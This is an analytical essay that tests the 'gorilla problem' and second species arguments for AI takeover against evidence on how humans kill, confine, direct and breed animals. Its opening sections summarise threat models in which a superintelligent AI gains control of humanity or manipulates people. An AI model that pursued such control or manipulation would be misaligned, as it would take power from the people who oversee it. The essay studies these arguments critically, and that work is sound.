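# How far greater intelligence gives control over another agent: the evidence from humans and animals

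## The argument from humans and other animals

Humans are the most intelligent animals, and they have the most control over which species live and where. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) attribute this power to intelligence and warn that a machine much more intelligent than humans would gain the same power over humans. They usually mean a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost all cognitive tasks.

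Nobody has observed a superintelligence trying to control people, but people have long tried to control less intelligent animals, which have their own motives and share almost no language with humans. People have shot animals, fenced them in, trained them and bred them. Some of these efforts work extremely well and others hardly work at all, often on the same species, so the record is a fair test of how much control greater intelligence gives.

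### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length, he writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage leading to humans. Gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them. The problem is whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Russell assumes in this passage that human control over other species is "a result of our intelligence".

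The comparison has reached a wide audience. Russell explained it in December 2025 on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, in the episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). In October 2026, The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) had a headline about whether AI could put humans in zoos, as humans have done with gorillas.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives a fuller version, the "second species" argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. Once AIs surpass humans at the tasks by which humans keep that control, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo breaks this into four claims:

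1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The animal comparison bears mostly on the claim about gaining control. Assuming the other claims are true, Ngo is more confident of this one than of those about the AIs' autonomy and goals. But he says the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well humans cooperate. He adds that humans succeeded because of their relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence.

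*Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk), by the research group AI Impacts, starts from the premise that humans dominate other species primarily because of superior cognitive abilities. It offers a rough test of dominance: when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way. A shorter version in the group's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* credits "cognitive and coordination abilities" instead. Adding coordination makes the premise about humans easier to accept, since wiping out a species is rarely one person's work, but the conclusion then follows only if AI also surpasses humans at coordinating.

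Stripped of the premises about what AIs will want, these versions share an inference that the animal record can test:

1. Humans have a large cognitive advantage over other animals.
2. Humans control other animals.
3. They have this control mainly because of their cognitive advantage.
4. So an agent with a large enough cognitive advantage over another agent can control it.
5. A superintelligence would have such an advantage over humans.
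6. So a superintelligence could control humans.

Russell defines an agent, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, as an entity that perceives and acts, which includes people, robots and gorillas. The conclusion uses "could" because whether an AI would want to control anybody is a separate question.

The obvious problem with the argument is that it generalizes from humans to all agents. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to have dominated them. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the same point with chimpanzees, which never controlled the fate of mice, and calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". These examples refute the simple rule that a smarter species controls a less smart one. They are consistent with a weaker rule, that control appears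 only once an agent can plan and invent well enough and has a reason to seek control, as elephants have no obvious reason to do with moths. But the evidence for the weaker rule comes from the only species that ever crossed that threshold, so the way to learn more is to examine which animals humans control and for what purposes.

A related claim is that less intelligent things do not control more intelligent ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that they have a poor track record of doing so, and notes that tigers and gorillas, though far stronger than people, now depend on people for their survival. Hinton allows one exception. According to Fortune (2025), he told a conference in Las Vegas that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. The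 baby has this control because of the mother's own motives, not because it outplans her. If the exception holds, what the stronger party wants can matter more than which party is smarter.

Sceptics draw the opposite lesson from the same animals. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a conference talk, cites a cat that will not enter its carrier and Australia's failed campaign against emus as evidence that a much more intelligent agent can still fail to control a less intelligent one.

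### Cognitive advantage and the other human assets

Whether the inference is interesting depends on what "intelligence" means. In a Reith Lecture excerpted in McCarty's *tracking an unattributed quotation* (2021), Russell says humans are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, a definition that AI researchers borrowed in the 1950s. This definition is sensible for building machines, but poorly suited to testing whether intelligence gives control. If an agent's objective is to control another agent, then a sufficiently intelligent agent will succeed more or less by definition, and no fact about gorillas or emus could count against the inference.

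Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and explicitly excludes broader notions like "achieving objectives". Similarly, one agent has a cognitive advantage over another if it is better at learning, predicting, planning and inventing. By this definition, a person can have an enormous cognitive advantage over a cat and still fail to get what they want from it. The advantage also has to be reasonably broad. AI Impacts gives the example of a calculator, which is better than any human at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone.

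The same page quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2015 described how such an advantage might turn into power. Bostrom said chimpanzees have not found humanity's off switch because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. This mechanism is plausible and more specific than "humans are smarter", but it covers only part of what happens when people deal with animals. Transpolitica lists two reasons besides cunning why gorillas, elephants and tigers do not overwhelm humans: technology, such as spears, tranquilliser guns and enclosures, and strength of numbers.

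People use five assets to move a tiger from one enclosure to another: intelligence, numbers, tools, stored knowledge and human bodies. A vet sedates the tiger with a factory-made dart gun, using a drug dose based on what earlier vets learned and wrote down. Several keepers then lift the sleeping animal onto a stretcher by hand. Somebody has to plan all this, and the tiger could not have planned anything like it. But a clever person alone with the tiger, with no gun, drug or colleagues, would be in serious danger.

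How much each of them contributed is an open question. Someone used intelligence to develop the gun and the drug, so a defender of the inference can fairly attribute part of their effect indirectly to intelligence. Others hold that accumulated culture explains human dominance more than individual cleverness does. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla comparison leads listeners to picture themselves as helpless without establishing which capacities would make humans so. Butterick, who is quite worried about AI, argues in *Domination* that an entity that could control people by other means would not need superior intelligence, and expects that the first AI to do this may well be "brutally stupid". If so, the gorilla comparison could lead people to overestimate the danger from clever machines and underestimate the danger from stupid ones.

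### Four kinds of control

Control is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome in another agent's behaviour or fate, reliably and without unacceptable effort or loss, even when that agent would not choose the outcome itself. A farmer who opens a gate onto fresh grass and watches the cows walk through has shown knowledge of what they want but not yet control over them, though that knowledge may be very useful later. The outcome must also be one the controller chose. When people clear a forest for farmland and the apes in it die, people have determined the apes' fate but may not have set out to kill them, so even total harm does not require control in this sense.

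Control comes in four kinds, which differ in what the controller is after:

- Removing an agent. A farmer shoots a wolf that has been taking lambs.
- Confining an agent. A zoo keeps a tiger behind a fence.
- Directing what an agent does. A rider gets a horse to turn left.
- Changing what an agent wants. Shepherds breed from the dogs keenest to circle and gather sheep, until puppies take to it with little teaching.

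Success at one kind of control is weak evidence of success at another. A person with a rifle can quickly kill a wolf but has almost no chance of making it herd sheep, even though the cognitive gap between them is the same in both tasks. A wolf regards sheep as food and has no reason to bring them to anyone unharmed. Dogs descend from wolves and do herd sheep, but it took a great many generations of breeding to produce them.

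The kinds of control have no fixed order of difficulty, and killing is not always the easiest. A student can teach a laboratory rat to press a lever for food, while cities with poison, traps and full-time exterminators still have rats, though the student is dealing with one rat and the city with all of them. Zoo keepers can confine a tiger for life, but it would be dangerous for them to enter its enclosure and try to make it obey. A falconer's bird, by contrast, flies free several times a week and could leave, but it usually returns to the glove for meat.

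This matters for the gorilla problem because human power over wild gorillas is mostly the power to destroy or spare them, and humans do not direct their daily lives. AI Impacts' land test likewise records who gets the land, which depends on removing animals or keeping them out. Some arguments about AI go further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of reasoning about AI risk, found six chains of argument, from four speakers, that an intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable. In the study's summary, a vastly more intelligent entity can "model, predict, and exploit" less intelligent beings, and the chain ends in manipulation and abuse as well as catastrophe. Manipulating people means directing them, so this step needs evidence that animals do what people want. Evidence that humans can drive gorillas to extinction does not support it. Removal alone would still be very bad for the species removed,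 so the threat of extinction does not depend on the step about manipulation.

### How to tell how much control someone has

Russell describes the problem of control as "retaining absolute power" over machines more powerful than humans. No animal keeper has absolute power over the animals, and if control required it, there would be no examples of control anywhere. Control comes in degrees, and four measurements cover most of what matters: how often the controller achieves the aim, what resources that takes, how long the effect lasts, and whether it continues when the controller is absent.

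A single success rate can mislead because it leaves out how much effort a method takes and how long its effect lasts. Suppose a gardener wants to keep deer away from the vegetables. Running outside and shouting works nearly every time and takes little effort on any one evening, but the deer may be back within the hour, and the gardener can't do it while asleep. A tall fence takes far more effort at the start, then works for years with nobody there. Even so, the two methods have about the same success rate.

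How long control lasts is easy to overlook while the stronger party is winning. AI Impacts, in its list of objections to the second species argument, notes that more powerful countries did not generally wipe out the countries they colonized, most of which eventually became independent. Someone who measured control early in a colonial period would therefore have reached a very different conclusion from someone who waited. Control may also fail when the controller is absent, and this is most likely when control consists of directing another agent's behavior. A fence confines sheep overnight without help, but a dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is in the room has learned something about the owner, who has less control over the dog than it seems.

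### Reinforcement and punishment

Much of how people direct animals relies on consequences that follow a behaviour and change how often the animal repeats it. Reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent, and punishment makes it less frequent. Either can be positive, meaning that the consequence adds something to the animal's situation, or negative, meaning that it takes something away, regardless of whether the treatment is kind.

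| | The consequence adds something | The consequence takes something away |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour becomes more frequent | Positive reinforcement: a dog sits and gets a piece of meat | Negative reinforcement: a horse walks forward and the rider stops pressing with the legs |
| The behaviour becomes less frequent | Positive punishment: a cow touches an electric fence and gets a shock | Negative punishment: a puppy bites too hard in play and its owner ends the game |

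The terms are defined by their effect on behaviour, whatever the trainer intends. An owner who shouts at a barking dog means to punish it, but if the dog barks more from then on, perhaps because it likes the attention, the shouting was reinforcement. Negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely, as when the horse in the table learns to walk forward more readily, though people often use the term to mean punishment. Both can involve something unpleasant. The rider has to apply pressure before releasing it can reward the horse, so negative reinforcement often relies on coercion, meaning control by physical restraint, pain or threat, as the electric fence does.

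## Restraint, confinement and punishment

A riding horse weighs around half a tonne, and no rider could hold one that pulled away with its full strength. Riders still stop and turn horses with light pulls on a rein. Getting to that point takes four steps, and people follow much the same sequence with other animals stronger than themselves:

1. Capture. People get hold of the animal, for example by driving a horse into a small pen or sedating an elephant.
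2. Restraint. Ropes, a halter or a wall keep the animal from leaving or hurting anyone, so a trainer can work close to it.
3. Pressure and release. The trainer uses negative reinforcement, ending the pressure as soon as the animal complies.
4. Avoidance. The animal learns what comes just before the pressure and acts early enough to escape it altogether.

Physical strength matters most in capture and restraint, where people make up for their weakness with tools, drugs and helpers. After that, the method depends on what the animal learns, which may not be what the trainer intended.

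### The bit and the rein

A bit is a metal mouthpiece with a rein at each end. When the rider pulls the reins, the bit presses on the horse's mouth. The rider lets go when the horse slows or steps back. Eisersiö, Byström and colleagues (2021), in *Rein Tension Signals Elicit Different Behavioral Responses*, measured the pull on the reins of 20 horses standing in a stable aisle. A handler beside the horse pulled the reins lightly, then harder, until it stepped back, and then released them. She did this eight times per horse with a bit and eight times with a halter, which presses on the nose. In over 90% of the 320 trials, she began to let go within a second of the horse starting to step back.

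In 18% of trials the horse avoided the real pull by stepping back while the handler was still picking up the reins. Picking them up put an average of about 9 newtons on the horse's head, slightly less than the weight of a litre of water. Practice can also reduce the effort needed. In *Effects of pre-conditioning on behavior and physiology of horses* (2017), horses that repeated a simple task finished it sooner and under less rein pressure.

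A horse that throws its head down and gets a release learns to throw its head down, because the release is the reinforcement. Eisersiö and colleagues suspect that some of their horses had learned this, since they pushed their heads forward or down against the rein, which can pull the reins out of a rider's hands. A rider who never releases the pressure gives the horse no reason to prefer stepping back to anything else it might try.

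Pulling harder on a horse does little to make up for releasing the pressure too late. The odds that a horse would toss its head, open its mouth or resist in a similar way rose by about 5% for each extra newton of force and 34% for each extra second of pulling. The pulling may not have caused the resistance, because the handler also pulled longer and harder when a horse resisted. The comparison between bit and halter is more informative. After adjusting for the horses' other behaviour, they stepped back about half a second sooner with the bit, and with less tension. But they also resisted the bit much more often, and without that adjustment the two devices did not differ significantly in speed or tension. The bit, though harsher, therefore had no clear advantage overall.

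The experiment did not vary the timing of the release, so the argument that timing matters more than severity rests mainly on how negative reinforcement works. That argument applies to teaching an action, whereas experiments with dogs suggest that severity matters more when the aim is to stop one.

### Does whipping make a racehorse faster or straighter?

Jockeys use the whip in a way that should teach a horse very little. In *An Investigation of Racing Performance and Whip Use by Jockeys*, Evans and McGreevy (2011) point out that jockeys hit horses while they are accelerating or when they can't accelerate any further. A blow during acceleration punishes what the jockey wants, and an exhausted horse can do nothing to make the blows stop. The whip might still startle a horse into running faster, so its effect on speed needs measuring.

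Evans and McGreevy studied five races of 1,200 to 1,250 metres at one Australian track. Stewards counted whip strikes on video, and sensors timed each horse over the last three 200-metre stretches. Jockeys whipped 47 of the 48 horses in the analysis, and the other horse won after being ninth with 400 metres left. The horses averaged 11.64 seconds for the first of these stretches, when none were whipped, 11.77 seconds for the second, when half were whipped, and 12.14 seconds for the last, when the median horse took six strikes. Horses that finished in the top three had received more strikes near the end, but jockeys whip horses already well placed, and a horse's position with 200 metres to go was the best single predictor of a top-three finish.

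This doesn't show that whipping slows horses down, because the horses were tired by the end and might have slowed even more without it. The researchers also excluded any horse whipped before the last 400 metres, so the first and fastest stretch was necessarily free of whipping. They accept that the whip may affect individual horses.

Britain offers a better comparison. In its "Hands and Heels" races, apprentice jockeys carry whips but may use them only for safety or to get a reluctant horse moving at the start. Thompson, McManus and colleagues (2020), in *Is Whip Use Important to Thoroughbred Racing Integrity?*, compared 67 of these races with 59 ordinary ones (1,178 starters in all), matched for course, distance and number of runners and similar in class and ground. If jockeys need the whip to steer, stewards should have reported more horses drifting off line or getting in each other's way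 in the Hands and Heels races. They reported 24 incidents of interference in the Hands and Heels races and 37 in the ordinary ones, and neither interference nor drifting differed significantly.

The result on speed is less clear. Races with whipping were 0.51 seconds faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The standard error was 0.35 seconds, so the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 1.2 seconds to a loss of about 0.2. At the speeds Evans and McGreevy recorded, a horse covers about eight metres in half a second, enough to decide many races. Thompson and colleagues correctly concluded that they had no evidence of an effect on speed, but their study was too small to rule out one that would matter to a jockey. The apprentices' inexperience might also explain part of the difference. One of the researchers works for Animal Aid, an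 animal rights group.

In Australian harness racing, the horse pulls a driver in a light cart. *Longitudinal trends in the frequency of medium and fast race winning times* (2018) found that winning times did not get slower after the authorities tightened the whip rules, although times were already improving. So the whip probably doesn't help with steering, and any speed it adds is likely to be under 1% in a race lasting a minute or more.

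### Electric collars against rewards in dogs

An electric collar lets a trainer shock a dog from a distance. Two trials compared these collars directly with rewards and had opposite results.

China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, studied 63 dogs whose owners had sought help with their behaviour, mostly for chasing livestock or other targets. Trainers nominated by the collar industry taught one group of 21 with electronic collars and a second group without shocks. Other trainers taught a third group mainly with food. Over five days, the dogs trained with collars obeyed the first "come" 71.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the group taught by the same trainers without shocks and 82.5% for the group taught mainly with food. All three groups ignored the command altogether only 2 to 3% of the time.

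*Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) reports a trial in which dogs had to stop chasing a strip of plastic that a motor pulled around a field. For one group, the trainer said "banana" and gave a shock through a collar when the dog reached the lure. The other dogs first learned that "banana" meant a treat, and then had to turn back from the lure to collect one. All six collar dogs in the analysis stopped chasing within two sessions and passed three tests in the same field. None of the 11 food-reward dogs passed any test. In a fourth test, with a new lure in a new field, four of the six collar dogs chased again according to the abstract, but only two according to the results section.

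| | China and colleagues | Johnson and Wynne |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Come or sit on command | Stop chasing a fast lure |
| Where the dog was | Usually within a metre of the trainer | Free to run in a field 53 metres long |
| Strength of shock | Adjusted to each dog's sensitivity | Started at level 6 of 10 |
| Trainers | Different trainers for the reward-focused group | The same two trainers for every group |
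| Dogs in the analysis | 63 | 17 |

The difference in task probably explains most of the disagreement. A dog standing near its trainer loses little by coming when called, so a treat can easily be enough. A dog in full chase is already enjoying itself, so the treat has to be better than the chase. A shock at the moment of contact makes the lure itself unpleasant, so the trainer doesn't need a reward that can compete with the lure.

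The strength of a punishment also matters. Sargisson and McLean (2021), in a commentary on *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, cite early laboratory work in which punishment suppressed behaviour best at the highest acceptable intensity. They argue that the shocks in the trial by China and colleagues were probably mild. Johnson and Wynne chose not to start with weak shocks and build up, because animals can habituate to shocks that increase gradually.

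Both trials have serious weaknesses. Sargisson and McLean object that the reward-focused group had different trainers, at a different place and time of year, and that the dogs were very obedient from the first day. Cooper, Mills and China (2021), in *Response*, defended their work and attributed some of the statistical criticism to misunderstandings. The objection about trainers weakens the case that rewards work better than collars, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups that had the same trainers, where adding the collar made no difference to how often the dogs came when called.

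The other trial was very small, and the researchers removed two further collar dogs because they exceeded the approved limit of 20 shocks. The food-reward dogs had only one 20-minute session of treats before they faced a lure, so they had little chance to learn. *What evidence can validate a dog training method?* (Bastos, Warren and Krupenye, 2024) questions whether the training protocols were suitable. *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods* (DeLeeuw and Williams, 2026) calls this the only published randomized controlled trial on the question, but notes that nobody checked whether food was the best reward for these dogs. The trial shows that shocks can stop a chase quickly, but not that rewards would fail given more time or a better choice of reward.

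### Breaking elephants

Force can also provoke an animal to fight back. Johnson and Wynne summarize a study by Schilder and van der Borg in which a few police and working dogs snapped at their handlers during shock training. Most handlers can tolerate this from a dog, but an elephant's trunk can easily lift most people (*Zoo Visitors’ Most-Liked Aspects of Elephant Encounters*, 2024), so anyone who shares a space with an elephant needs it to obey.

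About 15,000 Asian elephants live in captivity, perhaps a quarter of the species. Nobody has bred them selectively for tameness, so people have to tame each one. Crawley, Nandar and colleagues (2024), in *Asian elephant calf physiology and mahout perspectives during taming in Myanmar*, followed 41 calves, most of them about four years old, through traditional taming at camps supplying elephants for timber work. On the first day, the staff gave the calf a mild sedative, led its mother away, and tied the calf with ropes around its legs and shoulders and a band around its chest. They gradually removed the ropes and band over a week to ten days. Trained adult elephants helped control the calf and accompanied it on walks. Several times a day, a group of mahouts (elephant handlers) surrounded the calf and rubbed it all over while singing. Later, they began to teach it commands. The intensive phase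 took a month, and further training continued over months and years.

Each calf had two to four head mahouts, four to seven helpers and the young man who would become its own mahout, and a vet stayed in the camp. As with moving a tiger, intelligence was only one of several assets the job required.

Taming also harmed the calves. Levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscles release into the blood, rose by a median of 591% over the first ten days, probably because the calves struggled against the ropes. Cortisol, a stress hormone, was highest on the first day and then fell, but one measure based on white blood cells took up to two months to settle. Earlier research on the same population found that deaths rose by more than half around the age of taming, although that death rate has since fallen considerably.

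When Crawley and colleagues asked mahouts whether reward without punishment would be enough, 60% said no. About two-thirds of those cited the danger to mahouts, and many feared being crushed. The mahouts had little experience of using reward alone, so their answers are weak evidence that it would fail, but better evidence of the danger to handlers if it did.

Many handlers of tamed elephants carry an ankus, or bullhook, which *Welfare Assessment and Activities of Captive Elephants in Thailand* (2020) describes as a metal hook on a long handle. The handler presses it against the elephant's skin and removes it when the elephant moves as told, so at its mildest it works like a rein. It can also cause considerable pain, and animal activists argue that using it is always cruel.

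Even an elephant with years of training can kill its keeper. In January 2011 an elephant crushed a keeper to death at the Knoxville Zoo in Tennessee. Later that year the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, the main body that accredits American zoos, adopted a policy of moving its members towards protected contact, in which a barrier always separates keeper and elephant. According to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Exporting Welfare Findings to Different Animal Subpopulations* (2019), keepers in this system may not punish the elephants or try to dominate them, and rely on rewards instead. Zurich's zoo switched to protected contact in 2014. *Epidemiological, serological, and viral genomic analysis of an outbreak* reports that from then on its elephants could choose whether to take part in any interaction, including medical sampling.

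With protected contact, keepers give up some control over what the elephant does but keep control over where it lives. This works well for a zoo, which mainly needs its elephants to be present and healthy. It doesn't work for a logging company, because a mahout can't ride an elephant from behind a barrier. Most captive elephants in Asia still work in direct contact with people.

### Tilikum

The orca Tilikum lived in much closer confinement than a logging elephant, which spends its time off work in the forest. A capture crew took him from the sea off Iceland in 1983, when he was about two, and he lived in tanks until he died in 2017. People controlled what he ate, where he swam and which other whales he met, and they trained him with rewards to perform for crowds.

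In 1991, at a marine park in Canada, the orca Tilikum and two others drowned a trainer who had fallen into their pool. SeaWorld in Florida then acquired him and did not let its trainers swim with him. In 1999 its staff found the body of a man who had entered Tilikum's pool at night, though nobody saw how the man died. In February 2010 the trainer Dawn Brancheau was lying on a platform just under the surface, and Tilikum was supposed to imitate her by rolling onto his back. He pulled her into the pool and killed her.

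Tilikum performed as his SeaWorld trainers wanted on the vast majority of days, but one failure was enough to kill someone, and neither experienced trainers nor special rules prevented it. Safety regulators then required SeaWorld to keep trainers behind barriers or at a distance from orcas during shows, and a federal appeals court upheld this in 2014. Like the zoos with their elephants, SeaWorld came to rely on separation, which protects people even when they fail to predict the animal's behaviour.

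### What force can and can't get from an animal

Force works best when people need an animal to be somewhere, to keep still, or to leave something alone. A tank or a rope holds an animal whatever it wants or has learned. Punishment can also keep a trained animal in place for a while. Johnson and Wynne describe a study of 42 police dogs by Salgirli and colleagues. With an electric collar, 39 of the dogs learned to stay at heel instead of going for a decoy, at least when the researchers tested them an hour later.

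Avoidance can last much longer and doesn't always need a supervisor. In one of Johnson and Wynne's tests, the owner and trainer left the field, and the collar dogs still ignored the lure. New Zealand uses shocks to teach hunting dogs to avoid kiwi, the country's flightless birds. Johnson and Wynne cite records of nearly 1,200 dogs in this programme, 89% of which needed only one shock in their first session. Of 55 dogs that other researchers tested a year after training, only 12.7% showed any interest in the kiwi stimuli. One or two shocks therefore gave a lot of lasting control, but the trainers used stuffed or frozen birds and feathers, so the results don't establish how the dogs would treat a live kiwi in the forest.

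It is harder to get useful work from an animal by punishing it than to stop it from doing something. A dog can obey the rule "don't touch the kiwi" by doing almost anything else, but to come when called it must do one particular thing, and it can't learn what that is from pain alone. This may be why the collar added nothing to recall in the trial by China and colleagues. The evidence from trainers who use punishment is mixed. DeLeeuw and Williams interviewed 35 American dog trainers, about half of whom used aversive methods. Both groups named positive reinforcement as their most frequent and effective method, but the trainers who used aversive methods rated punishment just as highly when they scored each method separately.

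Myanmar's timber elephants are the best counterexample, since they do skilled work after a taming that relies heavily on force, but force is only part of how people control them. Traditional elephant training generally mixes punishment with rewards, and the Myanmar calves keep learning for years after the ropes come off. Every adult elephant has a mahout responsible for it, and none is sent out to move logs alone. Reins also require a person's continued presence, because they direct a horse only while someone is holding them.

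## Killing and excluding unwanted animals

Often people just want an animal to go away. A farmer with mice in the barn can kill one with a trap. Killing every mouse there is a much bigger job, because one surviving pair can replace the rest within months. Even if the farmer succeeds, mice from the fields will move in unless something stops them. Killing individuals, removing a population and keeping it out are different tasks, and people can be very good at one while failing at another. Biologists call the removal of every member of a population from a defined area eradication.

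### How much killing it takes to shrink a population

Suppose a population multiplies by λ each year when nobody removes any animals, so λ = 1.2 means 20% growth. If people remove a fraction p of the animals each year, the remaining fraction, 1 − p, then multiplies by λ. The population shrinks only if λ(1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be greater than 1 − 1/λ.

The thresholds below use growth rates for culled populations from Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*.

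| Animal | λ | Share that people must remove each year |
|---|---|---|
| Feral horse | 1.20 | More than 17% |
| Feral goat | 1.75 | More than 43% |
| Feral pig | 1.86 | More than 46% |

If hunters shoot 300 of 1,000 horses, the other 700 become 840 by the next year. If they shoot 300 of 1,000 pigs, the other 700 become about 1,300. The same hunting success shrinks the horse population but leaves the pig population growing by 30% a year. Smaller animals can be much harder to control. *On rate of increase (r)*, a study of wild mammals in Australia, estimated that halting population growth at its fastest would require removing 65% of foxes and 97% of house mice each year.

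Hone, Duncan and Forsyth found in *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals*, using data from 64 species, that the share of a population people must kill each year to wipe it out falls steeply as the age at which females first breed rises. A female gorilla usually has her first infant at about ten and then waits around four years for the next. People could therefore wipe gorillas out by killing a few percent of them a year, which makes gorillas much easier to exterminate than mice, even though they are much cleverer.

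The threshold can also rise during a campaign, because the survivors have more food. On Raoul Island, off New Zealand, hunters took 12 years to remove the goats. Bomford and O'Brien report that the vegetation recovered between annual culls and the remaining goats doubled their birth rate, so the hunters had to kill twice as large a share of the population to keep it shrinking. The survivors had also learned to avoid hunters and dogs. Finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, on an island of less than 30 square kilometres, and each of the last five cost $10,000.

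### Humans as predators

People kill adult fish and carnivores at much higher rates than other predators do. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that hunters, fishers and wild predators kill each year. People killed adult prey at median rates up to 14 times those of other predators, with the largest difference for fish. On land, people killed large carnivores at rates 9.2 times higher than other predators did, and medium-sized carnivores at rates 4.3 times higher, according to Hakai Magazine's *Humans Kill 14 Times More Adult Fish Than Wild Predators*. But hunters kill adult herbivores such as deer at about the same rate as other predators do, according to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015).

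The figure for fish compares people with one wild predator species at a time, so it does not show that people take most of the fish. The fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn raises this objection in comments published in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators*. Fifteen species eat round sardinella, a small Atlantic fish. The top three take 71%, 44% and 40% of it in a year, but most of the others take almost none, so the median is 1%. Hilborn compared 223 fish stocks and found that fishing killed about half as many adults as natural causes, mostly predators, did. The comparison still supports the claim that people usually kill more than any one competing species does, which is the relevant claim when comparing humans with other animals.

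Technology explains much of this. University of Victoria's *The beast within* attributes human killing rates to advanced weapons, cheap fossil fuel and professional fleets.

A high killing rate doesn't necessarily reduce a population, and people may not want it to. Hilborn gives the example of sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska. Fishers have worked there for over a century and take about two-thirds of the returning adults, but the stocks are at record levels because managers let enough fish through to spawn.

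Killing also affects the animals that survive. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, put cameras and speakers at waterholes in and around Kruger National Park. When an animal came within about ten metres, the speaker played people talking calmly, lions snarling, dogs barking, gunshots or birdsong, all at the same volume. Across 4,238 trials with 19 species, animals were twice as likely to run when they heard people as when they heard lions, and they left the waterhole 40% faster. Elephants were more likely to run when they heard lions, but they often ran towards the speaker, and some attacked it. They never attacked a speaker playing human voices, and they left the water sooner when they heard people. In similar experiments elsewhere, the median response to people was 2.1 times as strong as the response to the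 local top predator, according to *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer*.

People can easily use this fear to keep animals out of an area. Zanette and colleagues cite experiments in which recorded voices kept wildlife out of areas of several square kilometres for up to 16 weeks, and suggest driving rhinoceroses away from poachers the same way. But most of the fear is an unintended side effect. African parks depend on tourists who come to see the animals, but the animals can't tell tourists from hunters, so they fear both.

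### Clearing islands

People have removed whole populations most reliably on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) compiles 1,550 reported attempts to eradicate invasive mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 completed attempts without a later reinvasion, 1,081 (88%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 73% for mice to 96% for stoats, mink and similar predators.

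That rate leaves out 167 eradications after which the animals came back. If those count as failures, 78% of all attempts succeeded, but only 72% of attempts against rats, which account for 135 of the reinvasions. Spatz and colleagues note that people under-report failures, so the true rates may be lower still. Even so, the record is impressive, because these animals had survived centuries of traps and cats.

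Bomford and O'Brien list three conditions that an eradication can't do without:

1. People must remove animals faster than they breed, at every population density.
2. No new animals may arrive.
3. Every animal able to breed must be at risk from the methods used.

The sea keeps most new animals from reaching an island, and a team that kills all the rats within a few weeks gives them little time to breed. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, notes that some species need only one method applied once, such as aerial baiting for rodents. Teams used poison in 95% of the successful rat eradications for which Spatz and colleagues identified the method. Goats and other hoofed animals need repeated hunting, and teams often change methods to reach the last few. Goats are sociable, so hunters release a "Judas goat" wearing a radio collar and follow it to the others. This doesn't work on feral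 pigs, which are less sociable.

The median successful rat eradication covered only about 10 hectares, though teams have attempted much larger islands since the 1990s. The success rate was 82% on islands where people live.

Animals cleared from part of a continent can walk back in. Bomford and O'Brien could not find a single successful campaign against a well-established introduced vertebrate on any continent. California had officially eradicated one species of fruit fly 15 times. A later review, *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020), reports attempts on ever larger islands and even continents, and calls the global eradication of rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, probably the most remarkable success. Alberta in Canada has kept itself almost free of rats since the 1950s. Inspectors patrol a 600-kilometre strip along its eastern border and destroy the infestations they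 find each year, so the province must keep paying inspectors to keep control.

### Sterile insects

The last goats on Raoul Island were expensive to kill because hunters had to find them. The sterile insect technique avoids this problem by using males to find the females. Workers rear huge numbers of the insect in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and release them. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that don't hatch. The method suits the New World screwworm especially well because females of this fly usually mate only once.

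Suppose a wild population of flies has 1,000 females and 1,000 males, and would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. People release 9,000 sterile males each generation, which mix evenly with the wild males and compete equally well for mates. The last column shows the result if people instead poisoned 90% of the flies each generation.

| Generation | Wild females, with sterile releases | Share of matings that are fertile | Wild females, with poison |
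|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 5.3% | 500 |
| 3 | 132 | 1.4% | 250 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.1% | 125 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 63 |

Both methods prevent 90% of the reproduction at first. The poison keeps halving the population, while releasing the same number of sterile males becomes more effective as they compete with fewer wild males. Hunting usually becomes less effective as the population shrinks, because each remaining animal is harder to find.

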